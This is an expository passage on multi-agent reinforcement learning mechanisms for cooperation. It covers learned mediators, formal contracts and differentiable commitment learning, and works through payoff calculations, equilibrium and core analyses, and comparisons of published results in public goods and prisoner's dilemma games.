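In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) gave learning agents a choice almost as simple as whether to consent to the agreement in the Istanbul experiment. Each agent can let a *mediator* choose its move. The mediator also learns, and it plays for every agent that has committed to it.

### The mediated game

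An agent can contribute, keep its money or commit, and all agents choose at the same time. The mediator then sees who has committed and decides whether each of them contributes. This decision can depend on who has committed, but the mediator has no control over agents who haven't.

The agents are independent actor-critic learners, as in the experiment by Heitzig's team. Ivanov and colleagues did not share networks between them, so that any cooperation would have to come from self-interest. The mediator is also an actor-critic learner, but its critic estimates the payoffs of all agents, inside and outside the group, for any group that could form, so it needs every agent's rewards and observations during training.

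In the main example, three agents have one unit each and the multiplier is 2, so every unit contributed returns 2/3 to each agent. If agents outside the group keep their unit, the expected payoffs are:

| Agents committed | Mediator's policy | Each member | Each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | always contributes | 1 | – | 3 |
| 2 | always contributes | 1/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 2 | contributes with probability 0.75 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
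| 1 or 0 | never contributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Free-riding on a naive mediator

The *naive* mediator maximises the total payoff of its group. When a member contributes one unit, that member loses 1/3 and every other agent gains 2/3. The group's total payoff therefore rises by 1/3 in a group of two and by 1 in a group of three, so the mediator learns to contribute in both cases.

This is enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where nobody is left outside once two agents have committed. Without a mediator, the learners cooperated less than 1% of the time. With a naive mediator, they committed about 96% of the time. The mediator cooperated 98% of the time when both had committed and about 1% of the time when only one had.

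With three agents, the naive mediator's membership gets stuck at two. Either member would lose by leaving, because the mediator would stop contributing for the other and the leaver's payoff would fall from 1/3 to 0. The third agent would lose by joining, because its payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1.

The mediator can solve this by contributing less often for incomplete groups. If it contributes with probability 0.75 when two agents have committed, the third expects to earn $0.75 \times 4/3 = 1$ by staying out, the same as by joining. Full commitment is then an equilibrium. A higher probability would make staying out more profitable for the third agent, and a lower one would reduce the payoffs of the two committed agents without being needed for the equilibrium.

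### Two constraints and their prices

Ivanov and colleagues wanted the mediator to learn such a policy instead of receiving it from a designer, so they added two constraints. Let $V_i(C)$ be agent $i$'s expected payoff when the group $C$ has committed.

- *Incentive compatibility*: averaged over the occasions when agent $i$ commits, $V_i(C) \ge V_i(C \setminus \{i\})$. Members must do at least as well as they would have done outside.
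- *Encouragement*: averaged over the occasions when agent $i$ stays out, $V_i(C \cup \{i\}) \ge V_i(C)$. Outsiders must not do better than they would have done inside.

The constraints use averages because agents decide whether to commit before they know who else will. A mediator can always satisfy both constraints by doing what the members would have done on their own, so the difficulty is in also raising payoffs.

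*Lagrange multipliers* turn the constraints into prices. When the constrained mediator chooses for member $i$, it maximises

$$\sum_{j \in C} r_j + \lambda_i r_i - \sum_{j \notin C} \nu_j r_j.$$

The first term is the naive mediator's goal. The second gives extra weight to member $i$, and the third counts the outsiders' payoffs as a cost. The prices $\lambda_i$ and $\nu_j$ change during training. For an outsider, the update is

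$$\log \nu_j \leftarrow \log \nu_j - \alpha\left[V_j(C \cup \{j\}) - V_j(C)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If agent $j$ does better outside than it would inside, the bracket is negative and the price rises. The mediator's critic supplies both values, including the one for the group that did not form.

In the three-agent game, suppose that two agents have committed and $\lambda_i$ is close to zero. Contributing one unit is then worth $1/3 - 2\nu_j/3$ to the mediator, which is positive if $\nu_j$ is below 0.5 and negative if it is above. If $\nu_j$ were fixed, the mediator would therefore contribute either always or never. It can learn a probability in between only because $\nu_j$ keeps changing. When the mediator contributes too often, agents do better by staying out, so $\nu_j$ rises and the mediator contributes less.

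(Ivanov and colleagues stress that this isn't punishment, since members merely cooperate less when the group is incomplete. But it does cost the two members a quarter of their gain.)

Incentive compatibility matters most when the agents are unequal. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate, but the second agent can also sacrifice itself, so that the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. A naive mediator chooses the sacrifice because it gives the higher total payoff, and the second agent learns not to commit. The constrained mediator learned to choose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%. Both agents then committed at least 98% of the time, and the total payoff was about 4.35, close to the maximum of 4.5 that the constraints allow.

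At those rates, the first agent earns about 3.2 and the second about 1.2, so over 90% of the gain from cooperation goes to the first. The mediator maximises the total and gives the second agent only enough to keep it in the group.

### Results with 3, 10 and 25 agents

The main experiment used the one-step public goods game, with results averaged over ten training runs. Ivanov and colleagues scaled rewards so that 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody does. Because the game is linear, the scaled reward equals the share of agents who contribute.

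| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Reward without a mediator | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward with the naive mediator | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Agents committing to it | 66% | 16% | 12% |
| Reward with the constrained mediator | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Agents committing to it | 92% | 96% | 93% |

With three agents, the naive mediator's reward of 0.652 is close to the predicted two thirds. In the larger games, cooperation under the naive mediator collapsed, although a stable group of six was possible in both. Each unit contributed in these games returns 0.2 to every agent, so a group gains from contributing once it has six members. The sixth member gains 0.2 by joining, but an agent who joins a group that already has six members loses 0.8. If all agents begin by choosing at random among their three options, committing loses them reward on average,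 so they learn not to commit.

The constrained mediator captured 82–89% of the possible gain, compared with about 52% for the A2C learners in the climate game. The runs without a mediator are a control that the climate experiment lacked, and they leave little doubt that the mediator caused the cooperation. But these agents had only three options, and contributions were all or nothing, so they could not settle on a mediocre agreement as the two countries could.

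### Does the learned policy remove the temptation?

With three agents, the constrained mediator contributed with probability 0.774 for groups of two, slightly above the limit of 0.75, and 0.996 for groups of three. These rates imply that an agent who stays out while the other two commit expects $0.774 \times 4/3 = 1.032$, compared with 0.996 from committing. A lone defector therefore gains about 0.036. Under the naive mediator's learned policy, the gain is about 0.325, nine times as much.

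Strictly speaking, full commitment is then not a Nash equilibrium. But the agents committed only 92% of the time, and this changes the comparison. If only one other agent commits, joining it brings 0.258 instead of roughly nothing. Committing and staying out pay the same when each of the others commits about 93% of the time, very close to what the agents learned. The learners seem to have found an approximate equilibrium in which everyone occasionally defects. (The reported probabilities are probably averages over the ten runs, so the mediator may have stayed below 0.75 in some of them.)

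For $n$ agents and a multiplier $r$, a mediator that always contributes for the full group removes the temptation for a lone defector if it contributes for a group of $n-1$ with probability at most

$$\frac{(r-1)\,n}{r\,(n-1)}.$$

This is 0.56 for the ten-agent game and 0.83 for the 25-agent game. Ivanov and colleagues don't report the learned probabilities by group size for these games, so the same check isn't possible.

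### Why not insist on everyone?

A simpler mediator would contribute only if everyone commits. In the public goods game, committing to it is never worse than keeping one's money and is better when everyone else commits, but learners would rarely discover this. If ten agents choose at random among three options, the other nine all commit in only one of 19,683 games on average. Even at the 96% commitment rate in the table, all ten would commit in only about 67% of games if they decided independently. The constrained mediator does better because it still cooperates to some extent when a few agents don't commit.

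*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier comparison that is consistent with this. It tested a "punishing" mediator, which uses its members to harm outsiders as much as possible until everyone joins. In randomly generated games, the mediator's results got worse as the number of players or actions grew, and very few agents delegated to it when there were many actions.

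Their alternative, the Pareto mediator, asks each agent which action it would take and whether it wants to delegate. It then looks for the best joint result for those who delegate that leaves none of them worse off than the actions they named. In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation a strong equilibrium. In the three-agent public goods game, though, it would have the same weakness as the naive mediator, because it would contribute for any two agents who delegate and the third would earn 4/3 by staying out.

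### Ten rounds and longer commitments

Ivanov and colleagues also tested a ten-round game in which agents started with one unit and could contribute half of what they owned each round. With three agents and a multiplier of 2, full cooperation increases everyone's wealth by 50% per round, to 57.7 units at the end. Agents could commit either for one round at a time or once for the whole game.

| Three agents | One round at a time | Whole game |
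|---|---|---|
| Reward without a mediator | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Reward with the naive mediator | 0.145 | 0.963 |
| Reward with the constrained mediator | 0.478 | 0.986 |

If the same agent stays out in every round, the two members end with 4.7 units each and the outsider with 15.7. The three agents' average is 8.3, or 14.5% of 57.7, which matches the naive mediator's 0.145.

The outsider is richer than its partners but would have been far better off with the 57.7 it could have earned by committing every time. If the others always commit, its best plan is to commit for nine rounds and keep its money in the last, which earns 64.1. The outcome was therefore not even a Nash equilibrium, perhaps because an agent observes only the round number and its own wealth. Committing in the first round leaves it with 1.5 units instead of 1.67, and it can't see that the others have become richer and will contribute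 more later.

With a whole-game commitment, this becomes a single choice between ending with 57.7 and 15.7, and nearly everyone commits even under the naive mediator. Longer commitments also let the mediator offset a loss in one round with a gain in another. In a two-round prisoner's dilemma, the first agent lost 1 from mutual cooperation in the first round, and both agents gained 2 from it in the second. The first agent committed in the first round about 1% of the time when it could commit to each round separately, but 99% of the time when it had to commit to both rounds together.

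With ten agents and a multiplier of 5, the naive mediator's reward was zero even with whole-game commitment. The constrained mediator reached 0.729, with 90% of agents committing. In the three-agent game, the constrained mediator reached only 0.478 when agents committed one round at a time. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used one fixed constraint weight per agent for all situations, or because a mediator can achieve less with short commitments.

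### Groups that leave together

The two constraints cover only agents who stay out alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in strong mediated equilibria, and *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that they showed several classes of mediators can guarantee that strong equilibria exist. Ivanov and colleagues left strong mediated equilibria to future work because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

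Three agents can form 7 possible groups, ten can form 1,023, and 25 can form more than 33 million. In a symmetric public goods game, however, only the size of a group matters. With three agents and the ideal policy of 0.75, if two agents leave together, the mediator contributes nothing for the third. If the two who left both contributed, they would earn 1/3 each instead of 1. All three together can't improve on 1 each, so full commitment is already a strong equilibrium.

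The ten-agent game needs only four conditions. The mediator must contribute with probability at most 0.56 when it has nine members, 0.63 when it has eight, 0.71 when it has seven and 0.83 when it has six. If five or more agents leave, they can't all gain, whatever the mediator does. Protection against groups would therefore have required few extra conditions in the games that Ivanov and colleagues used, and the strictest condition is the one for a lone defector. The exponential growth in the number of groups becomes an obstacle when agents differ. For example, the 27 regions of the competition's climate model form about 134 million groups, each with its own interests.

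### What the mediator does for the players

The mediator finds compatible offers and conditions, a task the CCF mechanism leaves to the players. The agents only decide whether to accept. The mediator can also change several contributions at once. If it acted for two countries at a mitigation rate of 0.4, it could raise both rates gradually, because every small joint increase up to 0.6 raises their total payoff. This would remove the obstacle that probably stopped the A2C learners.

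But the players need a trusted party that has access to everyone's payoffs during training and is meant to maximise the total, whereas the CCF mechanism needs only a fixed rule for matching offers. Zhu and colleagues, whose method outperformed a mediated baseline in later tests, object that a central altruistic mediator may be ineffective when collective and individual interests clash strongly. International climate policy is an example, since governments would have to agree on who trains the mediator and how it weighs their interests.

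### Later mediators

Two later designs give the mediator less power. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025), it decides only which agent moves first in each round. It aims to maximise the payoff of the worst-off agent and can reward fair behaviour by letting an agent lead again. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), the mediator only recommends actions. It has to learn how much agents could gain by ignoring its recommendations, and meanwhile uses a Lagrangian method to keep those recommendations worth following.

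A mediator that only recommends actions can't solve a one-shot public goods game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that defecting remains the dominant action whatever the mediator recommends. They tested mediators that act for their members, and let the players write the mediator's policy. The players were language models from 2024 and 2025, instructed to maximise their own points. Each player proposed what the mediator should do for every possible number of members, and the players then chose one proposal by vote.

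In their three-player public goods game, everyone earns 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everybody does. The models averaged 1.017 without a mediator and 1.237 with one, and the second figure is about 47% of the possible gain from 1 to 1.5. The good design is a mediator that contributes only when all three players delegate to it. If it also contributes when only two delegate, the third player earns 2 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. Delegation by everyone was a Nash equilibrium under 80–89% of the mediators the models proposed for the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. The rate was about 22% lower in the public goods game, where GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often proposed mediators under which it was not an equilibrium.

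Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. The average payoff rose to 1.5, the maximum, as models that delegated unreliably became rarer. Universal defection is still an equilibrium even with a good mediator, as it is with CCFs, but the simulated population did not end up there.

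## Learned agreements, with and without payments

An agent that uses a mediator only decides whether to let the mediator act, and the mediator works out the terms. Two other methods leave the terms to the agents. With *formal contracts*, one agent proposes payments that would make cooperation worthwhile for everybody. In *differentiable commitment learning*, there are no payments. Each agent proposes its own action, and the combined plan becomes binding if all of them accept it.

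### Contracts that move rewards

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2022) adds a round of negotiation to a *Markov game*, a game with many steps in which the agents' actions determine both their rewards and the next situation. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect if all the others accept. If anyone refuses, they play the original game. A contract fixes how much reward passes from one agent to another in each situation, depending on what they do. Whatever one agent receives comes from the others. Agents can still act as they like under a contract, as long as they make the transfers it requires.

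In the three-player token game from the opening section, contributing a token costs a player 1 and returns 0.6 to that player. Suppose the players accept a contract under which anyone who holds back a token pays the other two a total of 0.5. Holding back a token then saves 0.4 but incurs a penalty of 0.5, so contributing everything becomes each player's best choice whatever the others do. Each player gets 8 instead of 0, and nobody pays the penalty.

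Haupt and colleagues prove that every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* of the game with contracts maximises total welfare if the agents can observe the full situation and the space of possible contracts is rich enough. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the strategies remain a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach. This excludes empty threats, such as an agent's threat to refuse a contract it would gain from accepting. Roughly, a contract space is rich enough if the proposer can attach a payment to any action in any situation, and if the payments can be large enough to outweigh any gain from deviating.

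Every equilibrium has the highest possible total welfare, because otherwise the proposer could earn more by switching to a different contract. That contract would fine every departure from the plan with the highest total welfare, with fines so large that following the plan is best for each agent whatever the others do. It would also include fixed payments that leave each of the other agents slightly better off than without a contract. They would accept, and the proposer would keep the rest of the gain.

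This guarantee is stronger than the corresponding one for conditional commitment functions, under which universal refusal remains a Nash equilibrium. With contracts, the other agents see the proposal before they answer, and refusing a good one leaves them worse off.

But the same reasoning implies that the proposer gets the whole gain. In the token game, player 1 could propose that everyone contribute all ten tokens and that the other two pay it 8 each. Player 1 would get 24 and the others 0, which is what they would get without a contract, though player 1 may have to leave them a tiny amount to make sure they accept. This outcome maximises total welfare, and it is an equilibrium because no player can gain by deviating alone. But it isn't in the core, because players 2 and 3 could together refuse the contract, contribute ten tokens each and earn 2 apiece.

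Two players can't form such a group, so the problem doesn't arise in the two-country climate game. There, the proposer would get 0.775 and the other country 0.721.

Payments can also support outcomes that conditional commitments alone can't. In Heitzig's example with three unequal countries, country 1 loses 5.5 from the cuts that maximise welfare. If the other two pay it at least that much, it has a reason to take part, and they still gain.

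The results depend on having a single proposer. The approach can fail if several agents make proposals, possibly because they compete for the surplus.

### Learning what a contract is worth

The theorem describes equilibria, but learners still have to find them. An agent can't judge a contract until it knows how everyone would behave under it, which is hard to learn if the agents rarely agree on one. The A2C learners in the 2023 experiment had a similar problem, because they experienced the benefit of a good offer only when both countries happened to make one.

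Haupt and colleagues deal with this by separating learning to play under contracts from learning to choose them. Their training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), first draws contracts at random and lets the agents play under them. Each agent's network receives the contract as an input, so the agent learns a single policy for the whole range of contracts. The agents then learn which contracts to propose and accept, already knowing how to play under each. The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent prepares for many possible reward functions at once. Here, each contract creates a different one.

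Drawing contracts at random works well only if useful contracts are common. The team therefore designed a small contract space for each game, in which a contract sets the size of one kind of payment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payment depends on who defects, and in the public goods game it depends on how much each agent contributes.

The contracts for the three sequential games needed more thought. In Harvest, agents gather apples that grow back more slowly where few remain, and a contract makes agents pay for taking apples from depleted areas. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody removes pollution from a river, and under the contract the other agents pay whoever cleans it. In Merge, cars and an ambulance approach a bottleneck, and the ambulance can pay the cars to let it through.

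MOCA led to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where selfish learners without contracts defect. It also improved on independent learning in the sequential games. There, the agents had to learn for themselves how to do what they were paid for, such as cleaning the river, but the designers had already identified which behaviour the payments should depend on.

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), the longer journal version, treats this design choice as a trade-off. It proves that richer contract spaces raise welfare in equilibrium, even when agents observe only part of the situation. But a richer space is harder to explore, so in practice the designer may do better with a smaller one.

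### Plans that need everyone's consent

Zhu and colleagues object that changing agents' rewards may not be feasible, and propose a protocol without payments, the *Markov commitment game*. At each step, every agent proposes an action. The agents then see all the proposals, and each decides whether to accept the combined plan. If all accept, they must carry it out; otherwise, each chooses its action freely.

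Each agent learns three policies:

- The *proposal policy* $\phi_i$ chooses the action that the agent offers.
- The *commitment policy* $\psi_i$ decides whether to accept, given all the proposals.
- The *action policy* $\pi_i$ chooses what to do if there is no agreement.

The rule requires unanimous consent, like the agreement in the Istanbul experiment, but the participants there couldn't change the terms. The commitment is simpler than a CCF because an agent offers one action, on the sole condition that everybody accepts the plan, instead of a response to every level of the others' contributions. Nobody has to reveal how they would have behaved in other circumstances.

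Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of this protocol in the prisoner's dilemma. Both agents propose to cooperate, and each accepts if the other has also proposed to cooperate. They refuse any plan in which they would cooperate while the other defects, and they defect if there is no agreement. If one agent proposes to defect instead, the other refuses, both defect, and the agent that deviated gets −2 instead of −1. The equilibrium is also strong, since no other outcome is better for both agents.

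Mutual defection is an equilibrium too, as with most of the mechanisms discussed so far. The learners therefore have to find the better one.

### How proposals take account of the answer

Suppose that agent 2 proposes to cooperate, and that agent 1 proposes cooperation with probability $x$ and defection otherwise. Agent 1 accepts every plan. Agent 2 accepts the fair plan, in which both cooperate, with probability $\alpha$, and the unfair plan, in which only agent 2 cooperates, with probability $\delta$. Without an agreement, both defect and get −2. Agent 1's expected payoff is then

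$$V_1 = -2 + \alpha x + 2\delta(1-x),$$

and raising $x$ changes it at a rate of $\alpha - 2\delta$. Proposing cooperation pays only if agent 2 accepts the fair plan more than twice as often as the unfair one.

At the start of training, agent 2 accepts almost at random, so $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both near one half. The rate is then −0.5, and the first updates push agent 1 towards proposing defection. Agent 2 gets −3 if it accepts the unfair plan and −2 if it refuses, and the push on agent 1 changes once agent 2 learns to refuse. So the agents have to learn to refuse before they can learn to make good proposals, and they must keep trying cooperative proposals in the meantime.

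Differentiable commitment learning (DCL) is meant to speed this up by giving an agent access to the other agents' commitment policies, which are neural networks that take the proposals as input. The agent can then calculate how a change in its own proposal would alter the others' probability of accepting, whereas an independent learner finds this out only from the rewards it receives.

For a game with one situation, the update to the parameters of agent $i$'s proposal policy is the average of

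$$R_i\,\nabla\log\phi_i(m_i) + R_i\sum_j \nabla\log\psi_j(c_j \mid m) + \big[Q_i(m)-Q_i(a)\big]\sum_j \nabla\mathbb{1}[c_j=1]\prod_{k\ne j}\mathbb{1}[c_k=1].$$

Here $m$ is the combined plan, $m_i$ is agent $i$'s proposal, and $c_j$ is 1 if agent $j$ accepts. $Q_i(m)$ is agent $i$'s estimated payoff under the plan, $Q_i(a)$ is its estimated payoff if the agents act freely, and $R_i$ is whichever of the two applies. The first term is the ordinary policy-gradient update from the opening section. The other two terms pass through the acceptance decisions. In the last term, agent $j$'s answer counts only when everyone else has accepted, because otherwise it can't affect whether there is an agreement.

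An answer is either yes or no, so it provides no gradient for training. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a *Gumbel-softmax* approximation, which replaces the yes-or-no choice with a smooth one during training.

They describe the resulting gradients as unbiased, but this looks doubtful. If proposals come from a fixed list, the first term is the complete gradient, because its rewards depend on whether the others accepted. The remaining terms seem to count that effect a second time. In the example above, agent 1 would then turn to cooperation once agent 2 accepts the fair plan roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as the unfair one, rather than twice as often. If so, some of the method's success may come from an extra push towards plans that others will accept.

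DCL also differs from independent learning in how it estimates payoffs. Each agent's critic takes all the agents' actions into account, so in a one-step game its estimates don't go out of date when the others change their behaviour. (The agents consider how others will answer a proposal now, but not how the answer will change what those others learn, which is the aim of opponent shaping.)

### Estimating the others' policies

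Agents with separate owners may be unwilling to share their networks, so in the decentralised version of DCL, each agent estimates the others' proposal, commitment and action policies, and how they value each outcome. It calculates its gradients from these estimates.

The agent obtains the estimates by applying the DCL learning rule to the observed play on the others' behalf, rather than by simply imitating what it has seen. It can then work out what the others would have learned, assuming they learn in the same way. Their rewards must also be visible, because each agent fits its estimate of another agent's values to the rewards the other received.

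The decentralised agents also reached mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though with larger swings along the way. Zhu and colleagues attribute the swings to poor estimates early in training.

### A penalty for bad proposals

Even with these gradients, agents may rarely try the plans that would benefit all of them. Zhu and colleagues therefore add an *incentive-compatible* penalty to the update of the proposal policy:

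$$\lambda\sum_j \min\big\{0,\; Q_j(m) - Q_j(a)\big\}.$$

The penalty is zero if nobody does worse under the plan than without one. Otherwise it grows with the losses of those who would do worse, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

In the example with the fair and unfair plans, the unfair plan leaves agent 2 one point worse off than no agreement. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the rate at which agent 1 benefits from proposing cooperation, which becomes $\alpha - 2\delta + \lambda$. When agent 2 accepts at random, this is positive if $\lambda$ is above one half. A large enough penalty therefore removes the initial push towards defection, even before agent 2 has learned to refuse. The listed settings don't include the value of $\lambda$.

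Zhu and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the agents self-interested, because they can still refuse any plan that doesn't benefit them. This is true when agents decide whether to accept a plan, but during training each agent also adjusts its proposals to avoid losses for the others, which a purely selfish learner wouldn't do. Ivanov and colleagues instead placed similar constraints on their mediator and left the agents' own goals unchanged.

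### The methods head to head

Zhu and colleagues compared DCL with independent PPO, MOCA and mediated learning, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the total payoff is −2 if both agents cooperate and −4 if both defect, the outcomes were:

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| DCL, centralised and decentralised | Mutual cooperation |
| Mediator without constraints | Second-best result |
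| Mediator with constraints | No convergence to either mutual cooperation or mutual defection |
| MOCA | Mutual defection |
| Independent PPO | Mutual defection |

The DCL agents learned to propose and accept cooperation with probability close to 1, and to defect whenever there was no agreement. They refused plans that would have exploited them, so a partner that always proposes defection gains nothing from them. They also accepted plans in which only the other agent cooperated, as expected of selfish agents.

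The unconstrained mediator had also done well in the prisoner's dilemma in Ivanov and colleagues' own tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the constrained mediator failed because its payoff estimates were inaccurate and the penalty weights in its objective kept changing during training.

Two longer games gave similar results. In one, two agents start at opposite ends of a strip of four cells and move for 16 steps. Each cell an agent advances adds 1 point per step to its own score and subtracts 2 from the other's. If both advance all the way, each loses 3 points per step, while if both stay at home, each gets 0. The DCL agents learned to stay at home, and none of the other methods converged to this behaviour.

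The other game shows how both agents can gain without payments. In each round, an agent can give way or insist. If one gives way and the other insists, the first loses 1 and the second gains 2. Otherwise both get 0. No plan for a single round benefits both agents, so neither has a reason to give way. The agent that gains 2 could pay the other between 1 and 2 points, leaving both better off. Without payments, they can take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. DCL agents learned to do this when Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several steps at once. Ivanov and colleagues' agents likewise accepted a loss in one round when a longer commitment included a later gain.

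Turn-taking works only if the game repeats and the agents can swap roles. In Heitzig's example, the welfare-maximising cuts leave Country 1 worse off every time, so committing to them for longer wouldn't help it.

### Why MOCA failed here and succeeded elsewhere

MOCA agents defected in the prisoner's dilemma, which seems to contradict the result MOCA's designers reported. Zhu and colleagues used the code Haupt and colleagues released, and attributed the failure to the lack of a specific contract space and hand-crafted rules. They don't describe the contract space they used.

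Suppose a contract sets one fine, which a defector pays to the other agent. In this prisoner's dilemma, any fine above 1 makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other agent does. If MOCA draws the fine at random between 0 and 3, two thirds of the contracts lead to mutual cooperation, and both agents would accept them.

If a contract specifies a separate payment of up to 3, in either direction, for each of the four possible outcomes, only about 3% of random contracts make mutual cooperation an equilibrium that both agents prefer to mutual defection. Many of the rest reward defection or make one agent pay the other for nothing. The agents would rarely see a contract worth accepting, and the proposer would have to search through many bad ones to find one worth proposing.

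The larger space includes every contract in the smaller one, so its best equilibrium is at least as good. The theorem is about such equilibria and doesn't predict which contracts a learner will find. MOCA's failure is therefore compatible with the theorem and the earlier experiments, but it suggests that the method depends heavily on a designer who knows which behaviour to reward.

The training settings may also have contributed. Zhu and colleagues list a bonus for random behaviour, starting high and fading during training, for DCL and the mediator but not for MOCA or independent PPO. The missing bonus hardly matters for PPO, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium without an agreement. MOCA could have reached a better outcome, and more exploration might have helped. Nobody appears to have tested MOCA with its original contract space against DCL under equal settings.

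DCL requires less knowledge of the game, since its agents propose ordinary actions and the protocol stays the same from one game to the next. In the prisoner's dilemma, there are only four possible plans, one of which is mutual cooperation, and choosing among them is much easier than choosing four payments.

### A public goods game with up to ten agents

The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents that can each contribute or not have 1,024 plans, and if each accepts at random, all ten accept in only one round out of 1,024. Zhu and colleagues tested DCL with the incentive-compatible penalty on public goods games with 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents, using five random seeds. The agents accepted the combined plan more than 99% of the time in every case. In the ten-agent game, if the agents decided independently, each accepted about 99.9% of the time.

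The penalty may make this possible. It depends on a plan's estimated payoffs, not on whether anyone accepted the plan, so agents can learn to make better proposals long before they reach unanimous agreement. But the experiment has no runs without the penalty and no other methods for comparison.

Zhu and colleagues interpret the results as high social welfare in all four games, but the payoffs look less uniformly high when compared with the maximum possible. As printed, their formula gives every agent 1.5 for each unit that anyone contributes. There would then be no dilemma, because an agent would gain 0.5 from its own contribution. Two agents could also earn a total of 4, but the reported total is 0.997. The numbers fit much better if the pot is shared equally, so that each unit returns $1.5/n$ to each of the $n$ agents. Every contributed unit then adds 0.5 to total welfare, and the maximum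 is $0.5n$.

On this reading, an agreement in which $k$ agents contribute gives each contributor $1.5k/n - 1$, which is positive only if more than two thirds of the agents contribute. The next table compares the reported totals with what the agents would earn if only the smallest such group contributed.

| | 2 agents | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum total payoff | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
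| Fewest contributors who gain | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total payoff with that number | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| The same, times the agreement rate | 0.996 | 1.491 | 1.992 | 3.469 |
| Reported total payoff | 0.997 | 1.491 | 1.989 | 3.659 |
| Share of the maximum | 99.7% | 99.4% | 79.6% | 73.2% |

For up to five agents, the prediction is within 0.003 of the reported total. For ten agents, the reported figure corresponds to about 7.3 contributors and varies more between runs, perhaps because some runs ended with seven contributors and others with eight. The agents thus seem to have learned agreements with at or near the minimum number of contributors needed for contributing to benefit them.

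This is an inference, since Zhu and colleagues don't report how many agents contributed, but they do write that "most agents" learned to propose contributions. The five-agent result is also hard to explain another way. If each agent proposed to contribute 80% of the time, the average total would be the same, but about 26% of the plans would have three or fewer contributors. Those contributors would lose by accepting, which doesn't fit an agreement rate of 99.6%.

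### Why the agents would stop at four

With five agents, each unit returns 0.3 to everyone, which leads to these payoffs:

| Contributors in the plan | Each contributor | Each non-contributor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | – | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| No agreement | – | 0 | 0 |

Suppose all five agents propose to contribute. If one of them proposes to contribute nothing instead, the other four still get 0.2 each, which is better than no agreement. They accept, and the free-rider's payoff rises from 0.5 to 1.2. If a second agent does the same, the remaining three would lose by accepting, so they refuse and everyone gets 0. An agreement therefore needs at least four contributors.

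The penalty doesn't change this, because it falls to zero as soon as nobody does worse than without an agreement. With two or three agents, the problem disappears, since everybody has to contribute before contributors gain anything. (Two contributors out of three would only break even.)

The four contributors could protect full contribution by refusing any plan that exempts the fifth agent. But they decide after seeing the proposals, when refusing lowers each one's payoff by 0.2. Selfish learners that respond to this loss will learn to accept. With CCFs, each agent can instead offer from the start to contribute only if all the others do, and it can't relax this condition after seeing the fifth agent's offer. The mediator in the previous section discouraged free-riding by contributing less for incomplete groups, which likewise lowered the payoff from staying out.

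### Is four out of five in the core?

For the plan with four contributors, one can check by hand whether any group could make all its members better off while everyone outside it contributes nothing.

A group that includes the free-rider would have to give it more than 1.2. The free-rider already receives the full return from four contributions and contributes nothing, and nobody else can contribute. If it contributes a unit itself, it gets back only 0.3. Therefore, no group can improve its payoff.

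That leaves groups of contributors. If all four act together, each unit contributed gives up 1 and returns 0.3 to each of them, a joint gain of 0.2. Four units give them 0.8 in total, which is what they have now, so they can't all gain. Three contributors alone would lose 0.1 in total on every unit, and smaller groups would lose more. The best these groups can do is contribute nothing and get 0, which is less than the 0.2 each member already has.

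The outcome is therefore in the core, although total welfare is a fifth below the maximum. Heitzig's theorem on strong equilibria implies that conditional commitments could support either this outcome or full contribution, even against groups that change their plans together. The same check shows that an outcome with seven contributors out of ten is also in the core.

The gains in these outcomes are very unequal. With five agents, the single free-rider gets 60% of the total. With ten agents, seven of whom contribute, the three free-riders get 90% of the total and each contributor gains 0.05.

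A formal contract could reach the full gain of 2.5 in the five-agent game, but in equilibrium the proposer would keep practically all of it. The other four agents could then refuse the contract, contribute without the proposer and earn 0.2 each, so the equilibrium isn't stable against groups. The agreement that the DCL agents apparently reached without payments is in the core, but its total gain is a fifth lower.

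## Learners that anticipate how others will learn

Zhu and colleagues' agents allow for how others will answer a proposal. Heitzig and colleagues wanted agents that also anticipate the others' next learning step, because a better offer pays off only after the other side has learned to accept it. Methods of this kind are known as *opponent shaping*: an agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the other agent learns. (The "opponent" may just as well be a partner.)

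### The extra term in LOLA

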